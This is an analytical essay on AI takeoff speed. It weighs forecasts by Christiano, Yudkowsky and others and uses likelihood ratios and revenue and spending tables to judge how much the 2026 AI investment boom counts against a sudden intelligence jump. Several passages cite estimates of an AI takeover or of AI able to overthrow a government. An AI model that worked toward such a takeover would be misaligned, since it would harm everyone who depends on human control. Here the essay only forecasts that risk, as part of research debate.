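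Researchers disagree about how much time is left. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would leave room for three four-year doublings in a row. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, leave almost no room for them. After METR's report on Anthropic, they all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. Only three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had given even odds that this would happen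 before 2029.

Christiano's own forecast has moved in the same direction. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (16 November 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance that developers would have superintelligence, meaning AI powerful enough to overthrow a government, within a year if they did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He also saw very little chance of getting through the transition "in a way that looks smooth".

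The chance Christiano now gives to superintelligence within a single year, by late 2027, is about as large as the chance he used to give to a fast takeoff at any date. The first estimate is about capability and the second about economic output, but superintelligence that soon would leave hardly any time for the growth he once expected to come first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, still quotes him as generally very happy with many of his past predictions about AI. Mowshowitz thinks the world Christiano now describes is remarkably close to the one Christiano might have described in 2016, except for the timing.

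The four-year test depends on timing, as Christiano said in 2021. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's prediction would change if all hell broke loose in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano answered that the prediction would have been wrong if "all hell" meant AI rebuilding the solar system, rather than just a feeling that things were crazy. He said that some important assumptions behind the forecast would have failed, and that he wouldn't put much stock in it at that point. Superintelligence in 2027 would come only two years after the date in Yudkowsky's question.

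## How strongly the boom counts against a sharp jump

In his 2023 exchange with Byrnes, Christiano proposed a way to calculate how far AI's growing impact should move people towards expecting a slow takeoff. On late-2026 figures, his method favours the slow view by about 3 to 1 if impact means revenue, and by more than 5 to 1 if it means spending. Both results depend on an assumption about the fast view that its proponents reject. Allowing for that, a ratio near 2 to 1 is easier to defend. This is enough to move an undecided reader a fair way, but hardly enough to affect someone who was almost certain.

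### How the calculation works

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is on one hypothesis than on another. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and it lands heads. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair coin does so half the time, so the ratio is 2 to 1 in favour of the coin being two-headed. Multiplying the earlier odds by the ratio gives the new odds. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should now give the two-headed coin a probability of about 67%, rising to 89% after three heads in a row, though a single tail would prove the coin fair.

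In Christiano's calculation, the slow view is like the two-headed coin. On that view, AI will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, so it is certain to pass $1 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion on the way. On the fast view, takeoff will interrupt this climb, but Christiano didn't know at what revenue. He therefore spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10 million a year, roughly what ten people in a basement might earn, to $10 trillion, just below the slow view's figure. That range contains six tenfold steps, so the fast view gives takeoff a one-in-six chance of starting in each.

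By the time AI's yearly impact reaches $1 billion, two of the six steps have passed without a takeoff. The chance of getting that far was four in six under the fast view and certain under the slow view, so the ratio is 1 ÷ (4/6), or 1.5. In general, the ratio is 6 ÷ (13 − log₁₀ of the yearly impact in dollars), where 13 is the logarithm of $10 trillion. It is 2 at $10 billion, 3 at $100 billion and 6 at $1 trillion, and it grows without limit as the impact approaches $10 trillion. Later steps therefore count for more. Going from $10 billion to $100 billion multiplies the odds favoring the slow view by 1.5, and going from $100 billion to $1 trillion doubles them.

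### Revenue and spending in 2026

Christiano guessed that revenue would reach $10 billion two or three years after 2023, if not sooner, and it did. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $6.5 billion a year at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. These are run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year. You and Bye also cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year.

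Spending is several times larger. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $777 billion in 2026. Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the research firm Dell'Oro expects all data-centre capital spending to pass $1 trillion this year. Estimates of "the AI market" also vary widely depending on what they count. The 2025 figures that Dubach compares in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* range from $37 billion for American companies' spending on generative AI to almost $1.5 trillion for everything that Gartner counts as AI spending worldwide.

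The last column of the table uses a top of $100 trillion instead of $10 trillion, a change Christiano offered to be more generous to the fast view.

| Measure of AI's yearly impact | Amount | Ratio for the slow view | Ratio with the higher top |
|---|---|---|---|
| US business spending on generative AI, 2025 | $37bn | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, August 2026 | $105bn | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Generative AI market, 2026 | $200bn | 3.5 | 2.6 |
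| Largest cloud companies' capital spending, 2026 | $777bn | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| All data-centre capital spending, 2026 | $1tn | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Gartner's total for AI spending, 2025 | $1.48tn | 7.2 | 3.8 |

Errors in the figures matter much less than the choice of what to measure. You and Bye point out that Anthropic counts the full price as revenue when a customer buys through a cloud platform, while OpenAI counts only its own share. But even if the two companies' true revenue were half the reported amount, the ratio would fall only from 3.0 to 2.6.

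Revenue is the better measure here because the calculation is about AI's impact on the world before takeoff, but revenue probably understates that impact. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano about coding assistants, Yudkowsky said that companies in a competitive industry may earn much less than the value they produce. If customers get five times the value of what they pay, a $200 billion market has an impact of $1 trillion and the ratio rises to 6.

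Anyone who accepted Christiano's argument in 2023 has already counted part of this evidence by applying a ratio of 1.5, so the growth in revenue to $105 billion gives them only another factor of two.

### Where the fast view puts its weight

Christiano chose the range, and Byrnes rejected it. If Byrnes is right that everyone could see long ago that ordinary AI would earn at least $1 billion, the range should start there, which lowers the ratio for $105 billion from 3.0 to 2.0. Also raising the top of the range to $100 trillion lowers the ratio to 1.7.

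A proponent of the fast view could go further and put all the weight on the last step, between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Revenue hasn't reached that step, so the ratio would be 1 and the boom wouldn't count against the fast view at all. A compromise that puts half the weight on that step and spreads the rest evenly over the five lower steps gives a ratio of 1.7 for the two companies' revenue and 2.0 for the cloud companies' spending.

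When Christiano asked why AI's impact would stop in that range, a commenter defending Yudkowsky gave a partial answer. Yudkowsky's theory is about the difference between weak and strong cognition, and the dollar figure depends on extra assumptions about what weak cognition is worth. High revenue can refute those assumptions without refuting the distinction.

That position is coherent, but its proponents have to show that the distinction is real. Christiano had seen only vague accounts of it and asked for a description of the tasks that language models can't do. Without one, proponents of the fast view seem to have moved the jump to the top of the range because AI has already passed the lower steps.

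Concentrating the weight also only postpones the evidence against a sharp jump. If the generative AI market tripled every year from $200 billion, it would pass $1 trillion in about 18 months, and at $5 trillion the evidence would count 3.3 to 1 against even the concentrated version. People who say today that the boom is no evidence because they always expected up to $10 trillion must treat the next few trillion dollars of growth as strong evidence.

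### Losing ground until the end

Another participant in the discussion thought the calculation was less impressive than it looked. Yudkowsky had thought AGI might have arrived by now, and Christiano hadn't. Its absence counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's view, but it supports the view that AGI is impossible as much as it supports Christiano's. Suppose a reader gives 40% to a fast takeoff, 40% to a slow one and 20% to none at all. If the other two views both expected AI to earn this much, a ratio of 3 against a fast takeoff lowers its probability to 18%, and raises a slow takeoff to 55% and no takeoff to 27%.

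Christiano largely agreed, provided "by now" referred to the size of AI's impact rather than the date. He wasn't sure he and Yudkowsky had different dates in mind. He preferred to say that Yudkowsky expects weak AI to have little impact, so each increase in its impact counts against Yudkowsky's view.

He had also anticipated the complaint that no evidence of this kind could ever favour a fast takeoff. Suppose Alice thinks the world will end at time 1, and Bob thinks it is equally likely to end at any moment between 0 and 1. Each moment the world survives makes Bob's view less likely, and by the halfway point the evidence favours Alice by 2 to 1. Christiano thought that such views simply work this way. The test is fair to Bob, because an early end would prove Alice wrong, just as one tail would settle the question of the coin.

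Bob could still win. From $200 billion, AI revenue would take about three and a half years to reach $10 trillion if it tripled annually, or about two years if it grew 7.5-fold annually, which is You and Bye's estimate of OpenAI and Anthropic's pace in 2026. If superintelligence arrived in 2027, it would come well before either date, and the slow view would turn out to be wrong even though the evidence had favored it more each year.

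The calculation also favors the slow view, because it assumes that everything observed so far was certain to happen if that view is true. In 2025, one commenter argued that people in 2021 would have been surprised that widely available AI could win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad and still have such small economic effects, and that this should surprise Christiano more than Yudkowsky. That seems right, because Christiano expected AI's usefulness to rise along with its ability, and the modest revenue of very able systems fits that expectation poorly. If AI this capable had only a 50% chance of earning this little under the slow view, but was expected to under the fast view, the ratio would fall from 3 to 1.5.

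### What a factor of two is worth

In June 2025, Greenblatt reached his estimate of about 2 to 1 by comparing how strongly each view had predicted heavy investment, rather than by using Christiano's formula. He added that this ratio makes little difference to someone who was already very confident.

According to Vanguard, the cloud companies' capital spending has since risen from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026. In Christiano's formula, this increase raises the ratio by about a quarter, so an estimate of 2 to 1 would become at most 2.5 to 1.

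Christiano gave a higher number in 2023, but for the claim that large deep-learning systems will transform the world. He thought rapid growth in revenue and investment was almost certain if that claim was true and perhaps 25% likely otherwise, so the growth favors the claim by about 4 to 1. *AI 2027* assumes the claim is true and still describes a takeoff of less than a year.

The commenter who defended Yudkowsky converted the 4 to 1 ratio into two bits (each bit is a factor of two) and was puzzled that Christiano thought this was a lot. Yudkowsky could say that he had made the adjustment and fast takeoff was still his leading hypothesis.

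| Earlier probability of a fast takeoff | After evidence of 2 to 1 against | After 4 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 90% | 82% | 69% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

The first row is the one-in-three chance that Astral Codex Ten attributes to Christiano. At the other extreme, two bits of evidence lower someone's probability from 99.9% to 99.6%, a change nobody else would notice.

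Christiano replied that evidence usually favors one realistic view of a messy subject over another by about a factor of two at most. He argued that a forecaster who starts at 99.9% and waits for overwhelming evidence won't do well in practice. Ten factors of two are enough to bring 99.9% down to 50%, so forecasters shouldn't ignore a couple of them every few years. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had scorned people who gave only a 50% chance that governments would handle Covid-19 as badly as they did, a mistake that amounts to a single factor of two.

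Christiano has the stronger argument in this exchange. The commenter's defence works only for someone with good reason to start out nearly certain, and even the commenter had some sympathy with the charge that Yudkowsky was overconfident to begin with.

### What investors are paying for

Spending is good evidence for gradual progress only if people would have spent much less before a sharp jump. Some investors may be spending because they expect one. DeLong, in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, writes that nobody really knows whether the buildout is for genuine productivity or "just option value on the First Coming of Digital God". Carollo and colleagues attribute the investment to current and expected demand for AI services. But a company that thinks superintelligence is two years away also expects enormous demand, so this explanation fits both gradual progress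 and a sharp jump.

Rivalry could produce the same spending whether or not a sharp jump is coming, because a company may build when its competitors do, whatever it believes about takeoff. Dell'Oro's analyst Baron Fung describes "an investment race". A year earlier, his firm had expected data-centre spending to reach $1 trillion in 2029 rather than 2026.

The companies may also be spending too much. Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, reports Gartner's estimate that data centres need to bring in $8.5 trillion by 2030 but will bring in at most $3.6 trillion. Peck (2026), in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, reports that the economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings found a gap of nearly $1 trillion between what six large companies have spent since 2024 and what they have earned from AI. Many of the chips lose their value after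 about five years, so the companies don't have long to close the gap. Cummings expects trillions of dollars in profits eventually, but not soon enough to justify the investment.

The boom is weaker evidence against a sharp jump if a race or mania could have produced it anyway. Suppose a boom this size has an 80% chance of happening if progress is gradual and a 20% chance if a jump is coming. The boom then favors gradual progress by 4 to 1. Now suppose there is also a 50% chance, in either case, of a race or mania that produces the boom regardless. The probabilities rise to 90% and 60%, and the ratio falls to 1.5 to 1.

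This doubt applies less to revenue, since customers have to find a product worth buying. According to DeLong, they paid about $30 billion for generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. That is another reason to prefer the ratio of about 3 to the one of more than 5.

Multiplying the two together to get 16 would also be a mistake. Revenue, spending and capability rise together because each one drives the others, so treating them as separate evidence counts the same information three times.

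### How abrupt the boom has been

Christiano remarked that a sudden leap to $1 trillion of research in one year would favour Yudkowsky, so the speed of the boom might matter as well as its size. Capital spending has risen much more gradually. In Vanguard's series, it grew eightfold in six years, from $97 billion in 2020 to $777 billion in 2026, and the largest rise in any one year was 87%. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* puts average growth at 70% a year since March 2023. On this test the boom favours Christiano, although spending on data centres is not the same as spending on research.

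The companies probably can't keep up this pace from their own income. Epoch AI finds that the cash from their operations is growing by only 23% a year. Analysts' forecasts in Vanguard's chart stay nearly flat from 2027 to 2030. If those forecasts are right, a sudden surge of money becomes a less likely cause of a jump.

Revenue has been much less steady, at least for individual companies. Christiano told Yudkowsky that if the world could end out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should also appear out of nowhere. Anthropic has come surprisingly close, with annualized revenue rising from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $9 billion at the end of that year and reportedly $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Epoch AI had earlier measured Anthropic's growth at about tenfold a year, against 3.4-fold for OpenAI.

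You and Bye suggest that coding agents passed a critical threshold of usefulness in late 2025, much as ChatGPT had three years earlier. OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022, and its revenue reached a rate of $1 billion a year during 2023. Yudkowsky would expect thresholds of this kind. In 2021 he suggested a bet that Christiano would win if income from Codex followed a smooth exponential and Yudkowsky would win if it looked "jumpier". They never agreed on how to measure it.

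Starting from $10 million in 2022, Christiano's guess that this income would double annually gives $160 million in 2026. If coding agents account for even a hundredth of Anthropic's revenue, the guess was far too low. But the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown faster each year since 2024, a steepening curve rather than a leap from nothing. The bet would have been hard to settle. The level of revenue therefore favours the slow view, while the shape of its growth more weakly favours the fast view.

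### Four versions of the fast view

The boom counts against some versions of the fast view much more than others, so a single ratio for all of them would be misleading. It counts most against the version in which a small team with modest hardware makes the jump, because the best AI keeps coming from the companies with the most chips. A ratio of about 4 to 1 against that version seems reasonable.

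The boom counts much less against a jump from an overlooked idea, since companies would fund language models whether or not a better method existed. It also pays for thousands more researchers, some of whom might have found the idea by now, so their failure to find it is slight evidence that it isn't easy to find. The boom doesn't count at all against a jump inside a rich laboratory, because the laboratory needs the money, and Aschenbrenner forecast most of it. It counts very little against a jump from self-improvement. Early investment leaves less room for a sudden increase in computing power, but it doesn't change how quickly improvements become harder to find.

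The ratios in the table are rough judgements, and the versions overlap, since AI could improve itself inside a rich laboratory.

| Version of the fast view | What the boom counts against | Ratio against it | What would test it better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small team | The belief that insight matters far more than computing power | 4 to 1 | Whether a leading system ever comes from a few dozen chips |
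| Overlooked idea | The hope that the idea is easy to find | 1.3 to 1 | Whether language models can keep building on their own discoveries |
| Rich laboratory | Nothing | 1 to 1 | Whether AI revenue reaches the trillions before any jump |
| Self-improvement | A jump caused by suddenly raising spending | 1.1 to 1 | Whether research keeps accelerating when computing power for experiments does not |

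Suppose that before the boom someone was 90% confident of a fast takeoff, giving 45% to a small team and 15% to each of the other three versions. The ratios above combine to about 1.75 to 1, so their confidence in a fast takeoff of any kind should fall only to 84%. Their confidence in the small-team version should fall to 18%, while their confidence in the rich-laboratory version should rise to 24%.
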